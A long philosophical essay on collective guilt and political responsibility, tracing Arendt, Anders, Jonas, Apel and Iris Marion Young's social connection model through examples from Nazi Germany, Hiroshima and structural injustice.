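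Feinberg's remark about Nazi Germany gives the silent citizen an excuse for not resisting openly, but hardly for failing to give a warning that carried little risk. The citizen's vote against Hitler makes no difference to his political responsibility. As Herzog explains Arendt's view, once a government is in office, those who voted for it and those who voted against it are equally answerable for its policy, because it is their community's policy.

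The child born in 1940 meets both of Arendt's conditions more clearly than the other three do, because she did nothing and did not choose to be German. Feinberg's conditions would exempt her while she was small, because she had neither notice nor control, but by 1961 she has both. If she stays in West Germany, she shares responsibility for whether its government compensates the victims. If she moves to Canada and becomes a citizen, she shares responsibility for what Canada does and has done, and because she was five when the war ended, she keeps no responsibility for Germany's past wrongs.

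## Responsibility for dangerous technology, 1956–1988

The philosopher Günther Anders, Arendt's first husband, fled Germany in 1933. According to an article in Historical Materialism, he was in the United States in 1945 when he learned of both the murder of Europe's Jews and the bombing of Hiroshima, and he came to see Hiroshima as the start of an era in which humanity could destroy itself. He thought the camps and the bomb raised the same problem, because both depended on large numbers of people doing ordinary jobs. The German debate had until then been about responsibility for past crimes. Anders, and later Hans Jonas and Karl-Otto Apel, extended it to catastrophes that people could still prevent.

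### What people can make and what they can imagine

In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), Anders described a growing distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He called it the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists related gaps he included under the name, such as those between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience. Compact's *Gunther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains that the limits of human imagination are old and caused little trouble until technology let people kill millions at once; Anders did not think people had become more wicked.

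Anders gave rough numbers in "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a short text published with the letters in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962). He wrote that a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten deaths, but can easily kill a hundred thousand people with a modern weapon. Horror normally restrains people from killing, but it does not grow with the number of victims, so it restrains them least from the largest crimes.

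Anders thought the division of labour made this worse, because most people at work no longer carry out a whole action. They "act with" others, or release a mechanism whose effects they never see. In the 1956 book he wrote that the employee in an extermination camp had, in his own eyes, merely worked, and that people assume work is decent whatever it produces. He thought people also divide up their worries by job, so they leave the bomb to politicians and generals and soon feel no need to fear it. Anders argued that nobody is competent to decide on the end of the world, so everyone has the same right and duty to object.

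The gap helps to explain why people don't feel guilty, but it seldom removes their reasons for refusing the work. Someone who makes a metal part without knowing that it is for a bomb is not guilty of making a bomb, unless he should have asked. But someone who does know has less of an excuse than one might infer from Anders's numbers. He can't picture a hundred thousand deaths, but he can picture one burned child, and that is enough for him to see that the work needs a very good justification.

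Anders wrote that people who know how far their actions reach into the future, and carry on as if they did not, commit "criminal negligence". He wanted them to train their imaginations and to examine their tools as strictly as their motives. A senior official in a nuclear programme might find nothing especially evil in his conscience, but Anders told him to ask what the weapon would do to people and to treat that as his own intention. By the same test, the railway clerk who scheduled the deportation trains would have to ask what his timetable was for, even if he hated nobody.

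### The weather pilot

On 6 August 1945 Major Claude Eatherly flew ahead of the bomber to Hiroshima and reported that the weather was good enough for the attack. In 1959 Anders read in *Newsweek* that Eatherly was in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. He had attempted suicide, forged a cheque and held up shops without taking anything. Anders wrote to him that technology had made it possible to become "guiltlessly guilty", and that what had happened to Eatherly could happen to anyone.

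Eatherly's doctors spoke of a guilt complex. Anders thought Eatherly's distress was a sane response to having helped destroy a city, and that his crimes were a way of seeking the punishment his country refused him because it regarded him as a hero. Anders suggested that he send a message to Hiroshima for the anniversary of the bombing, and Eatherly did. That summer, about thirty young women injured by the bomb wrote to tell him that they felt no enmity towards him and thought he was a victim of war too.

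Feinberg's conditions for ordinary liability help to make sense of the apparent contradiction in "guiltlessly guilty." Eatherly contributed to the harm, but if, as Anders believed, he learned about the atomic bomb only after the mission, he was not at fault for failing to foresee what it would do. In that case, he was not guilty of destroying Hiroshima by the definition of guilt used here. His position still differed from that of someone who had read about it in a newspaper. The British philosopher Bernard Williams later imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no spectator feels, and we would think less of him if he got over it very quickly. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, which seems a better name than guilt for what Anders admired in Eatherly.

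Anders made a stronger claim in January 1961, in an open letter to John F. Kennedy. He had just read Eichmann's plea that he was only a little cog, and he presented Eatherly as Eichmann's opposite, a man who refused to use the machine as an excuse. He wrote that morally there is no such thing as mere "co-acting", and that people must answer for what they do as part of a team as well as alone. Since team actions now have much greater effects than private ones, he argued, it matters more which teams a person joins. He called living blamelessly in private "child's play", because custom largely guides private conduct.

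Anders was right that taking part is something a person does, and Arendt gave a similar answer to the cog defence. But his comparison of Eatherly with Eichmann leaves out knowledge. Eichmann knew where his trains were going, whereas Eatherly, on Anders's account, did not know what he was helping to drop. If that difference doesn't matter, Anders was wrong to write "guiltlessly" in the first letter. The two letters are consistent if a person's blame depends on what he knew when he acted. Eatherly is then not to blame for his part in 1945, but he would have been if he had learned what the bomb did and then helped to drop another.

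In *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen*, Bauer (2018) concludes from Eatherly's case that individual responsibility is impossible in principle in such systems, although a person can recover some of it through remorse. This goes too far. Eatherly may not have known what he was taking part in, but other people designed the bomb, chose the targets and gave the order, and they knew a great deal about what they were doing.

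### The dispute over Eatherly's story

Anders made Eatherly famous before meeting him. In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie published *The Hiroshima Pilot*, which portrayed Eatherly as a vain man whose troubles had little to do with the bomb. Huie thought Eatherly had discovered that strange crimes brought him attention and kept him out of prison. *Atom-Age Martyr*, Time's review of the book, adds that Eatherly embellished his legend, for example by claiming that he had taken part in the raid on Nagasaki. Anders had told Kennedy that Eatherly gave the signal for both atomic missions.

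Ronnie Dugger, a journalist who knew and liked Eatherly, published a third account in 1967. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, which compares the three books, finds that Dugger largely refuted Huie's claim about the crimes. Dugger thought Eatherly's work for peace came from both vanity and genuine concern. Both he and Huie believed that Eatherly had been mentally ill at times, although Anders and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had insisted he was sane. Eatherly also had other reasons for distress. In 1946 he flew into a mushroom cloud during a test at Bikini and received too much radiation, and the next year his wife miscarried an abnormal foetus.

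The writers also disagreed about basic facts. Robert Jungk, who wrote the foreword to the letters, said that Eatherly left the United States in 1947 because its politics disgusted him. According to Texas Standard's *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on*, the Air Force discharged him for cheating on an exam, and he then joined a group of adventurers who wanted to overthrow the Cuban government. Jungk said that Eatherly kept sending money for his children after his divorce, while Huie blamed him for failing to support them. Jungk's standards of evidence inspire little confidence. He repeated a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery, and called it "more true than reality" while admitting that the man was running a chocolate factory.

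Huie's facts hardly weaken Anders's claim about divided labour, since any weather pilot would have served as an example. They are a bigger problem for his claim that a person's conscience can at least try to catch up with a deed of this size, because Eatherly was his proof. Anne Harrington, a researcher quoted by Texas Standard, still thinks Eatherly was the only person involved who struggled with the bombing for any length of time. That may be true, but with so much illness and invention in his story, it is hard to tell how much of his behaviour was remorse.

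### A letter to Eichmann's son

In 1964 Anders addressed an open letter, *We sons of Eichmann*, to Adolf Eichmann's son Klaus, who had been a child during the war. He didn't blame Klaus for being Eichmann's son, because nobody chooses their parents, but he thought it mattered whether Klaus would separate himself from what his father had done. He wrote that everyone is, in a wider sense, a child of Eichmann's world, where people may serve a machine for killing without resisting it or even noticing, and so anyone could become an Eichmann.

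Arendt had rejected that last idea, but Anders meant it more as a claim about people's situation than about their character. He argued that modern jobs can turn decent people into accomplices in mass murder. This is plausible, but Eichmann is the wrong example because he knew what his office was for. The railway clerk fits Anders's argument much better.

Anders also thought that the failure of imagination could be useful. If someone tries to picture what his work will lead to and can't, he should take that as a warning to stop. This rule would apply to the bomb-maker, but also to people who do good on a large scale. A nurse in a vaccination campaign cannot picture two hundred thousand children who will not die. Failing to picture the results is therefore a reason to find out more about the work, but it doesn't settle whether to stop.

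Anders ended by inviting Klaus Eichmann to join the movement against nuclear weapons. He got no answer and wrote again in 1988.

### Refusing to make the product

In an essay on the Hippocratic oath, which he reprinted in his 1972 collection of writings on the bomb, Anders wanted scientists, engineers and workers to make a promise similar to the one doctors make not to harm their patients. They would promise to find out whether their work contributed to mass destruction, directly or indirectly, and to refuse it if it did. He called a joint refusal of this kind a "product strike". Workers in an ordinary strike go back to making the same thing once their employer offers better terms, whereas workers in a product strike object to the thing itself. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes a strike as the most powerful way of not acting, which suited Anders's view that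 most people had lost the power to act in any other way.

Dries and Walker (2023) judge in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* that the 1972 collection came too late, because the protest movement it was meant for had already collapsed. The idea also faced practical difficulties, some of which Anders had discussed in his letters years earlier.

Eatherly hoped that scientists would stop work on nuclear weapons until international lawyers had set up a world government. He asked Anders whether they would give up their grants, their laboratories and their "first love", science. Anders answered that some would but others never would, because scientists are usually no more moral than average. He therefore wanted to change public opinion until anyone who worked on nuclear weapons felt surrounded by enemies. Physicists with weak consciences would then refuse the work for fear of ostracism. This might well work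 better than appealing to their consciences, and unlike the posters of 1945, it would condemn people for what they themselves were doing. But a hostile public may not distinguish carefully between bomb designers and other physicists.

Employers can also replace people who refuse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb, and his colleagues finished the work without him. A single refusal keeps one person from taking part, which Arendt admired in the few Germans who refused. A strike has to stop production, so it needs many people or people with rare skills. In 1957 eighteen leading German physicists declared that they would not help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. West Germany never built any, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to, so it is hard to say what the physicists achieved.

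Another difficulty is that a product strike can never be won permanently. Anders pointed out that even if people destroyed every bomb, they would still know how to build one, so they would have to keep refusing every day for as long as humanity existed.

The oath asks workers to refuse destructive work, but Anders had argued that the division of labour often keeps them from knowing what they are working on. An engineer who designs a switch may have no idea where it will go. The oath therefore has to include a duty to ask, and an employer's refusal to answer would sometimes be reason enough to leave. In the late 1980s he concluded that peaceful protest had failed, and defended violence as self-defence against those who put humanity at risk.

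### Jonas and the duty to the future

Hans Jonas had studied with Arendt and Anders in the 1920s. He also left Germany in 1933, and the Nazis murdered his mother at Auschwitz. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that traditional ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, because until recently people could do little to affect anyone else. Modern technology has effects that accumulate over generations and may be irreversible. He therefore proposed a new rule, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

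Jonas presented this as an addition to the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who had asked whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas thought that a generation could consistently want a short, splendid age followed by the end of humanity, so Kant's test could not rule that out. He therefore argued for a separate duty to ensure that there are human beings in the future, under which a person may risk his own life but not humanity's.

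Jonas also separated two meanings of responsibility. People are responsible for what they have done, and may have to pay compensation or be punished for it. They are also responsible for what depends on them. His main example was a newborn baby, whose helplessness creates a duty for anyone able to care for it, although the baby has made no agreement and can give nothing back. This duty comes from having power over something that can be hurt, so it extends to more things as people become able to destroy more. It does not arise from guilt, or from membership in a community, which was the source of political responsibility for Arendt.

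### Giving priority to the bad forecast

Nobody can predict the distant effects of a new technology with much confidence. Jonas held that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad one. His reasons were that people recognise an evil more easily than a good, that technology gathers momentum, which makes early mistakes hard to correct, and that a person who gambles with humanity's existence is risking something that does not belong to him. Anders had told his readers to have "the courage to be afraid", and Jonas similarly thought people had a duty to make themselves fear dangers too remote to frighten them naturally.

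The obvious objection to the rule is that somebody can always think of a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. One forecast is that the virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Another is that the laboratory closes, the virus spreads from animals anyway, and nobody has a vaccine. Both forecasts are bad, so the rule doesn't tell the laboratory what to do. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made the same complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he thought would forbid both acting and failing to act.

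Jonas had limited his rule in ways that partly answer this. He applied it to threats to the existence or essential nature of humanity, wanted serious grounds for the forecast, and was willing to leave smaller matters to trial and error. But he did not say how likely a catastrophe has to be. The rule forbids a great deal if a one in a billion chance of extinction is enough. Otherwise people have to estimate probabilities, and Jonas had introduced the rule because they often can't.

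The word "genuine" in Jonas's formula also causes trouble. In his 1958 book on the atomic bomb, Jaspers argued that a free people might have to risk nuclear destruction rather than submit to totalitarian rule, because life under such rule would not be worth living. Someone who agreed with him could say that surrender would also end genuine human life, and so use Jonas's formula to defend keeping the bomb. The best reply is that people can recover from tyranny, as Germany had, but not from extinction. That favours survival in this case, although a tyranny with much better technology might be harder to get rid of.

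### The parent and the statesman

Jonas took parents and statesmen as his models of responsibility. Both look after every aspect of other people's welfare, continuously and with the future in mind. They differ in that a statesman seeks his office and a parent's task ends when the child grows up. But Jonas thought that the statesman, like the parent, must act for people who cannot yet act for themselves.

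He doubted that democracies would do this well, because the unborn cannot vote. He considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily, and examined the prospects of the communist states at some length.

Government by guardians bypasses the people whom its decisions affect. A parent decides for a baby because the baby can't decide anything, but adult citizens can understand a risk and disagree about whether to take it. Such a government would also encourage the political passivity that Jaspers had criticised in Germans. Autocrats are also bad at heeding warnings, since the people around them are afraid to give any. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet authorities waited about a day and a half to evacuate the nearest town.

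The parental model does fit the unborn, who cannot vote or protest and so need somebody to speak for them. But an elected government can appoint people to do that without letting them overrule everyone else.

### Apel's co-responsibility

Karl-Otto Apel, who had served in the German army during the war, shared Jonas's fear that technology threatened human existence, but he wanted everyone affected to help decide what to do about it. He developed this view in *Diskurs und Verantwortung* ("Discourse and Responsibility", 1988) and in later essays. According to Buddeberg (2026), who applies his ideas to AI in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Apel held that all human beings share responsibility for finding problems, bringing them into public discussion, solving them and making sure that somebody takes on the necessary tasks. He called this co-responsibility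 and thought that people have it before anyone assigns them a particular duty.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who argues seriously claims to have reasons that others could accept.
2. In making that claim, he treats everyone who could take part in the argument as entitled to question him.
3. People can settle their common problems fairly only through this kind of argument.
4. So anyone who argues, even against co-responsibility, has already accepted a share in it.

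The last step is doubtful. A chess player accepts the rules while she plays, but they don't oblige her to start another game. Apel could reply that nobody can give up arguing, because even private thought consists of weighing reasons. That may show that the rules of argument bind everyone, but not obviously that everyone must look for problems or help to solve them.

The idea can be good even if this proof of it fails. Blame works best when somebody already had a duty and neglected it. Suppose a hundred factories each release a legal amount of waste into a river, and together they poison it. If nobody had the job of measuring the total, there may be nobody to blame. Co-responsibility requires people to notice the problem, discuss it and give somebody that job. If the official they appoint then takes bribes to ignore the readings, he is guilty in the ordinary way. Buddeberg stresses that Apel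 did not want co-responsibility to replace individual responsibility. Apel thought co-responsibility came first and made it possible to assign individual duties.

Apel disagreed with Jonas about what people are trying to preserve as well as who should decide. He objected that humanity could survive even if rich countries saved themselves and let poor ones starve. Jonas might answer that this would not be genuine human life, but Apel's rule excludes such a plan more directly, because the people left to starve would have a say and would certainly object.

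If everyone shares a responsibility, it may not lead anyone to act. If Feinberg's thousand swimmers are co-responsible for the drowning man, each can wait for the others. Apel would answer that they must first decide who goes in, but co-responsibility doesn't determine who should start that discussion. Buddeberg adds in a note that people's shares vary with their power to act, which helps a little. Knowledge should matter too, since the only person who sees a danger cannot leave it to others to report. If Anders's engineer finds out what the switch is for, co-responsibility gives him the definite task of telling people. It requires much less of most citizens, and it gives them no way to tell when they have done enough.

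Apel's account also depends on a public that can talk freely. A citizen who had voted against Hitler could not start a public discussion of the deportations in 1942 without going to prison or worse. Apel recognised that real conditions often make open argument impossible, and he allowed people to act strategically as long as they also tried to create the conditions for it. That would have given such a citizen little guidance, and Jaspers's advice to help someone in danger would have been more useful.

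By 1958 he could speak. That March the West German parliament approved equipping the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, and large crowds protested. The child born in 1940 turned eighteen that year and was too young to vote. But she was already co-responsible, so she had to find out what the weapons would do and join the argument about them, on whichever side she thought right.

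## Iris Marion Young and the dispute over separating guilt from responsibility

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young drew on Arendt to work out what ordinary people should do about harms their daily lives help produce. She died in 2006, and her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, appeared unfinished in 2011, as its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes. The book's third chapter, "Guilt versus Responsibility", defends Arendt's distinction and changes it in two ways. In the foreword, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that Young separated guilt and responsibility too sharply.

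### Four ways of living under the Nazis

Young worked from Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* and her essays on guilt and responsibility. She sorted people under Nazism by how they had acted:

- The guilty committed crimes or contributed directly to them.
- Passive supporters committed no crime, but they carried on with their lives in ways that helped to keep the regime in power.
- Some people distanced themselves from the crimes, either by withdrawing or by preventing some of the harm.
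- Others opposed the regime publicly.

Young thought that only the public opponents took up political responsibility, because she defined it as a duty to take a public stand on events that affect large numbers of people and to organise collective action against mass harm or for better institutions (quoted in Bueno Lamiel, 2020, *La responsabilidad política según Hannah Arendt e Iris M. Young*). A civil servant who resigns has stopped helping the regime, but he has not asked anybody else to stop. A farmer who hides a family has to keep it secret, so he cannot use his example to persuade his neighbours. Passive supporters had the same responsibility as the public opponents and neglected it.

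Anton Schmid, a sergeant in the German army in Vilnius, gave Jews forged papers and drove some of them to safety in army lorries until the army shot him in 1942. Hans and Sophie Scholl distributed leaflets against the regime in Munich, and the Nazis beheaded them in 1943. On Young's definition, the Scholls took up political responsibility and Schmid did not. This doesn't rank their courage or the good they did, and Schmid probably saved more lives. Her definition also requires public action, which a totalitarian government makes most dangerous. If hardly anyone could act publicly and live, it seems unfair to say that everyone else neglected a responsibility, and Arendt had accepted powerlessness as an excuse.

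Young could answer that people were not powerless from the start. In early 1933 Germans could still hold meetings and strike, but too many had stayed at home by the time they could help only in secret. This is a good reason to value early public action, but it applies less well to someone who was only fifteen in 1933.

The official who signed deportation orders is plainly guilty. The railway clerk who drew up the train timetables is also guilty if he knew what the trains were for, because his work was more than passive support. The silent citizen is harder to classify. He voted against Hitler, but if he then went to work, paid his taxes and said nothing, he gave the regime the same passive support as a neighbour who had voted for it. Resigning from something or warning someone would have distanced him from the crimes.

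### Two changes to Arendt

Arendt based political responsibility on belonging to a community that one cannot simply leave. Young called it a mystification to hold people responsible just because they are members, whatever they have done. She based responsibility on participation instead, arguing that people are responsible because their ordinary actions help to sustain the processes that harm others.

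Young also made political responsibility forward-looking. She complained that Arendt's version was "just as backward-looking as guilt" (quoted in Beck 2020, *Two forms of responsibility*). Young wanted people to ask how they could join with others to change a harmful process, and to study its history only to understand how it works.

Young made both changes because she was thinking about structural injustice, harm that many people produce together by mostly lawful actions, with no single culprit. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, gave the example of Sandy, a single mother with a steady job in a suburban shopping centre. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. She cannot afford the flats near her work, so she spends her savings on a car to commute from further away, and then cannot pay the three months' rent that a landlord requires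 as a deposit. She may become homeless although the developer, the landlord and the well-paid people who want to live in the city centre have all followed the accepted rules. What Young called the liability model requires tracing a harm to a person's voluntary act, which nobody can do here. Under her social connection model, everyone who takes part in the housing market, including Sandy, shares responsibility for changing how it works. Young wanted to keep the liability model as well, because she thought that a landlord who neglects his building, or a bank that refuses to lend in certain districts, deserves blame.

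### Is participation enough?

Basing responsibility on participation avoids some of the odd results of Arendt's account. A German emigrant's daughter in Brazil takes no part in German life, so she is not responsible for it. The child born in 1940 had no responsibility at five, because small children do not meaningfully sustain social processes.

But if participation were enough, a Pole forced to make shells in wartime Germany would share responsibility for the war. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it seems to matter because most participants also meet some other condition. They cause the injustice to continue, are morally responsible for it, benefit from it, have communal ties with its victims, or can do something about it. The owner of the factory where the Pole worked met most of these conditions, but the Pole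 gained nothing from the war and could do very little to stop it.

Young would probably have replied that victims can share political responsibility, and that this sounds cruel only to people who take responsibility to mean blame. That reply works for Sandy, who can join a tenants' association, but not for a man who would be shot for trying to organise anything. Young did say that people's power should affect what others expect of them, so her theory can excuse him, but the deciding factor is then his lack of power.

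In Beck's example of responsibility without participation, the rulers of a completely isolated country brutally repress its people, who need outside help. Foreigners have no social connection to the injustice, but they may still have a responsibility to help end it. Young has a fair answer, because she never said that social connection was the only reason to help. She wanted to explain the more specific responsibility of people whose own actions contribute to the injustice.

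Participation is least helpful in explaining old debts. In *Responsibility for justice*, a review of Young's book, Malpas (2013) reports that she rejected talk of guilt, debt or compensation when she discussed what Americans should now do about slavery, and based their responsibility on their present connections to its effects. Malpas replies that the history then adds nothing, since people should remedy a present injustice whatever caused it. A survivor of Auschwitz might have been living comfortably in New York in 1961, held back by no current social process in West Germany, but the West German state still owed her for what its predecessor had done. Membership explains why the child born in 1940, by then a young taxpayer, had to help pay, while participation explains a different responsibility, such as doing something about schools or courts that still treated Jews unfairly.

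Malpas thinks Young confused two kinds of responsibility when she criticised Arendt. Arendt was describing the responsibility that all citizens share equally for what their government does. Young was describing the responsibility that people bear, in different degrees, for harms nobody decided on. The two ideas do not conflict, and a citizen may have both kinds of responsibility at once.

### Does Arendt only look back?

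Piliero (2017), in *Debating Collective Responsibility*, defends Arendt against the charge that her account of collective responsibility is backward-looking. She argues that Arendt thought about responsibility differently in politics than in law and morality, and that collective responsibility, being political, is forward-looking for Arendt. She also argues that Arendt's view is compatible with Young's. Beck adds that Arendt, in her lectures of 1964 and 1965, also wrote of a "responsibility for the world", which does not depend on citizenship and which Young never discussed.

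Barry and Ferracioli (2013) help to settle this in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* by separating the grounds for holding someone liable from what the person is liable to do. Arendt's German citizen is responsible because of something in the past, but her responsibility is to act in the future, by voting for compensation or demanding that the courts prosecute murderers. Piliero is therefore right that responsibility in Arendt's sense is forward-looking. Young can still reply that Arendt grounds responsibility in the deeds of a state, and so has little to say about Sandy, whom no state has wronged by any single decision.

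### Nussbaum's objection

Nussbaum agreed with Young that people have a responsibility to change unjust structures. She did not see how it could stay free of guilt as time passes. Her objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a responsibility to help change some injustice.
2. She knows about it and could do something, but years go by and she does nothing.
3. If responsibility only looks forward, nobody can hold those years against her. She simply has the same task ahead of her as before.
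4. She could therefore neglect it all her life without ever being at fault.
5. That cannot be right, so at some point she becomes guilty of having neglected it.

West German politics offers a good test of Young's view. In 1965 the twenty-year limit for prosecuting murder was about to make it impossible to try many Nazi murderers. Parliament postponed the deadline that year, extended the limit in 1969 and abolished it in 1979. The child born in 1940 was 25 during the first debate and 39 during the last. Suppose she followed all three debates and thought the murderers should stand trial, but never wrote a letter, went to a meeting or voted with the question in mind. Young can say that in 1965 the woman has a responsibility to join the argument. By 1979 it seems natural to add that she should have done so and has no good excuse.

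Young's best defence is that political responsibility leaves people much choice. In her 2003 lecture she contrasted it with duties, which prescribe particular actions. A woman who ignored the debates about murder may have spent those years campaigning for better housing, and nobody can be expected to work on everything. Political responsibility also has no deadline after which a person has clearly failed. But this defence does not cover someone who chooses to do nothing at all. Similarly, a man who thinks he should give to charity, and is free to choose which one, has still failed if he dies rich without giving anything.

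Young came close to conceding the point. In a passage that Beck quotes, she wrote that people "can and should be criticised" for taking no action, too little action or ineffective action, but she did not want to blame them. Criticism without blame makes sense for ineffective action. If someone organises a boycott and it fails, her friends can tell her what went wrong without thinking worse of her. Such criticism makes much less sense for someone who knew, could have helped and didn't bother.

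Nussbaum's argument therefore seems to succeed, but it weakens the distinction less than one might expect. The woman in the example is guilty of fourteen years of silence, not of the murders or of the law that nearly let the murderers go free. Her silence counts as a fault only because she already had a responsibility that did not depend on guilt.

Van der Linden (2014), in *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, makes a similar complaint about Iraq. He credits Young's model with directing Americans towards dismantling the military machine that makes unjust wars likely. But he thinks it understates their culpability, as a political collective, for voting to continue the war when they re-elected George W. Bush in 2004. Voting is an individual act, and a voter who wanted an unjust war to go on may be to blame for it. But it is wrong to accuse the collective, because a charge against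 "the American people" includes the about 59 million who voted for Bush's opponent.

### Beck's case against the separation

Beck makes two claims, that the strict separation of political responsibility from blame is not Arendt's, and that it is untenable whoever holds it.

He points out that Arendt sometimes used "guilt" and "responsibility" interchangeably, and that she aimed her sharpest remarks about guilt at Germans who claimed to be collectively guilty. His most interesting evidence comes from her 1964 essay on dictatorship, where she called complete powerlessness a valid "excuse" for not taking responsibility for the world. People need an excuse only for something that would otherwise count against them. If powerlessness excuses a German in 1942 for staying out of politics, then a citizen of a free country who does the same may have no excuse, and others may blame her.

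But in her 1968 reply to Feinberg, Arendt said she agreed with his "firm distinction between guilt and responsibility". Beck has to explain this as a remark about collective guilt, which seems forced, since Arendt went on to define both terms in general. Arendt held that being politically responsible for something is different from being guilty of it, but not that neglecting a political responsibility can never make a person guilty. Separating these two claims reconciles the evidence. Young adopted the distinction and added the second claim, and Beck is right that she could not have found it in Arendt.

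To support his general claim, Beck imagines a very rich man who spends large sums on advertising, lobbying or even bribes to get policies that make an injustice worse. Some of this spending may be legal. It would be strange to say that the man has merely failed to take up a forward-looking responsibility, when he has used his power to do the opposite. Young might treat his conduct as an ordinary case for liability, because he and his actions are identifiable. But he acted politically and affected a social structure, so in this case blame and political responsibility concern the same conduct.

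Beck would replace Young's two models with a distinction between interactional responsibility, for how people treat those they deal with directly, and structural responsibility, for changing the conditions in which everyone acts. Both look backwards as well as forwards, and people can deserve blame for failing in either. Someone who donates to a charity that feeds homeless people and also campaigns for cheaper housing may be acting on both. This is tidier than Young's scheme because it separates the two responsibilities by what a person is supposed to do. But it gives up a part of Young's separation that was right. A tenant who rents a flat in an unjust housing market has done nothing wrong by renting it, and people are more likely to listen if told this at the start. Beck could have kept this part, since he agrees that nobody deserves blame merely for being connected to an injustice.

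Maeve McKeown's *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of injustice: those no one is in a position to remedy, those powerful agents could remedy but don't, and those powerful agents deliberately keep going because they profit. She blames the powerful for the last two kinds and says ordinary people have a political responsibility without blame. This account handles Beck's rich man well. It works less well for the woman who kept silent for fourteen years, because she had little power but enough to write a letter.

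### Does blame make people act?

Young also had a practical reason for not blaming people. In 2003 she argued that people who feel accused become defensive, look for someone else to accuse and resent having to do anything. To fix a housing shortage, people need to work together, but accusations set them against each other. She also thought that finding some people guilty tends to clear everyone else.

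Postwar Germany provides some support for Young's view, since the American posters of 1945 seem to have put many people on the defensive. But the posters were aimed at everyone in the street, including people who had done little or nothing, and gave no guidance on what to do next.

Barry and Ferracioli think that activists against sweatshops helped to mobilise consumers by blaming large companies such as Nike. Consumers came to feel that by buying the shoes they were taking part in something unacceptable. Barry and Ferracioli also argue that blaming one party need not clear another. If a factory owner neglects safety because the companies that buy from her keep demanding faster and cheaper work, she and those companies can both be liable for a worker's injury. A person can also be liable for harm that would have happened anyway. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house,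 and the fires join and destroy it, a court will hold both liable.

The logical point about clearing others seems right. But the fires are less like shopping than Barry and Ferracioli suggest. Each fire was enough to destroy the house, and lighting it was wrong in itself, whereas one pair of shoes makes almost no difference to a factory and buying shoes is not usually a crime. On motivation, the Nike campaign mostly blamed the company and gave shoppers a task, which Young did not object to. She worried about blaming the shoppers, and the campaign's success is weak evidence of what would have happened if activists had stood outside the shops calling customers criminals.

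Beck argues that people have learned about climate change and exploitative factories since Young wrote, so their problem is now more often indifference than ignorance, and blame may work better on them than gentle language. He admits this is an empirical question. The answer also varies from person to person, because an accusation that shakes a comfortable bystander may drive away someone who was about to help.

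### Gordon, Jaspers and Fanon

In *Iris Marion Young on Political Responsibility* (2007), the philosopher Lewis Gordon, a friend of Young's, discussed her 2004 article applying her theory to sweatshops. He read it as, in effect, applying Jaspers's book on German guilt to the United States and the rich world. But Jaspers had limited political guilt to the citizens of a state, and Gordon thought he had good reason to, because without some such limit responsibility would extend to everyone, everywhere and at all times. By including everyone, Young had in his view merged political responsibility with moral responsibility and was moving toward metaphysical guilt, the guilt of standing by while others suffer.

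Young has a good answer to most of this. Requiring participation limits who is responsible, even if many people still qualify. A shopper in Chicago is connected to the people who sew her shirts but not to the galley slaves of ancient Rome. Moreover, metaphysical guilt concerns wrongs a person could not have stopped, whereas Young asked people to act on wrongs they could reasonably help to change.

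Gordon's remarks about victims are harder for Young to answer. Young held that sweatshop workers share responsibility for ending their own exploitation, since conditions rarely improve unless workers organise. Gordon found it odd to say this of people in actual slavery, whose fight for freedom he would call a moral responsibility rather than a political one. Even "moral responsibility" may be too strong. Workers don't owe anyone their help just because it is needed, and a woman who stays out of the union because she would lose her job and her children would go hungry hasn't failed anyone.

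Gordon then turned to Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who joined Algeria's war of independence and wrote about colonialism. Fanon would have liked Young's insistence that oppressed people are agents. But an appeal to responsibility depends on its audience seeing the victims as human beings to whom they could owe something, and Gordon argued that racism exists to prevent people from seeing them that way. An owner who thinks of his slaves as things is consistent when he ignores their interests. On this view, oppressed people have to win recognition through political struggle before moral argument becomes possible.

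This explains a difference that Young's sorting of Germans leaves out. Some passive supporters knew that the deportations were wrong and were afraid to speak. Others had come to believe that Jews were not among the people who mattered, and no theory of shared responsibility would have persuaded them. Young could reply that most shoppers are not like this. Many had never thought about who made their clothes, and some changed their minds once campaigners told them. She also wanted workers and consumers to organise and pressure companies, so she was not relying on argument alone. Her theory suits thoughtless or frightened people better than people committed to domination.

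### Should people feel guilty?

People may feel no guilt for wrongs they committed, or feel guilty when they have done nothing. Writing in 2001 about reconciliation after great wrongs, the political theorist Andrew Schaap compared Jaspers's and Arendt's views of this feeling. Jaspers thought guilt purifies those who face it honestly, whereas Arendt thought it makes people less attentive to the world because they become absorbed in the state of their own souls.

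Jaspers's view is open to Heinrich Blücher's objection that it puts the wrongdoer's soul ahead of the victims' needs. Even if purification begins with making amends, as Jaspers held, it is risky to make reparations depend on remorse. A government can fund them with taxes, including taxes from people who feel no remorse.

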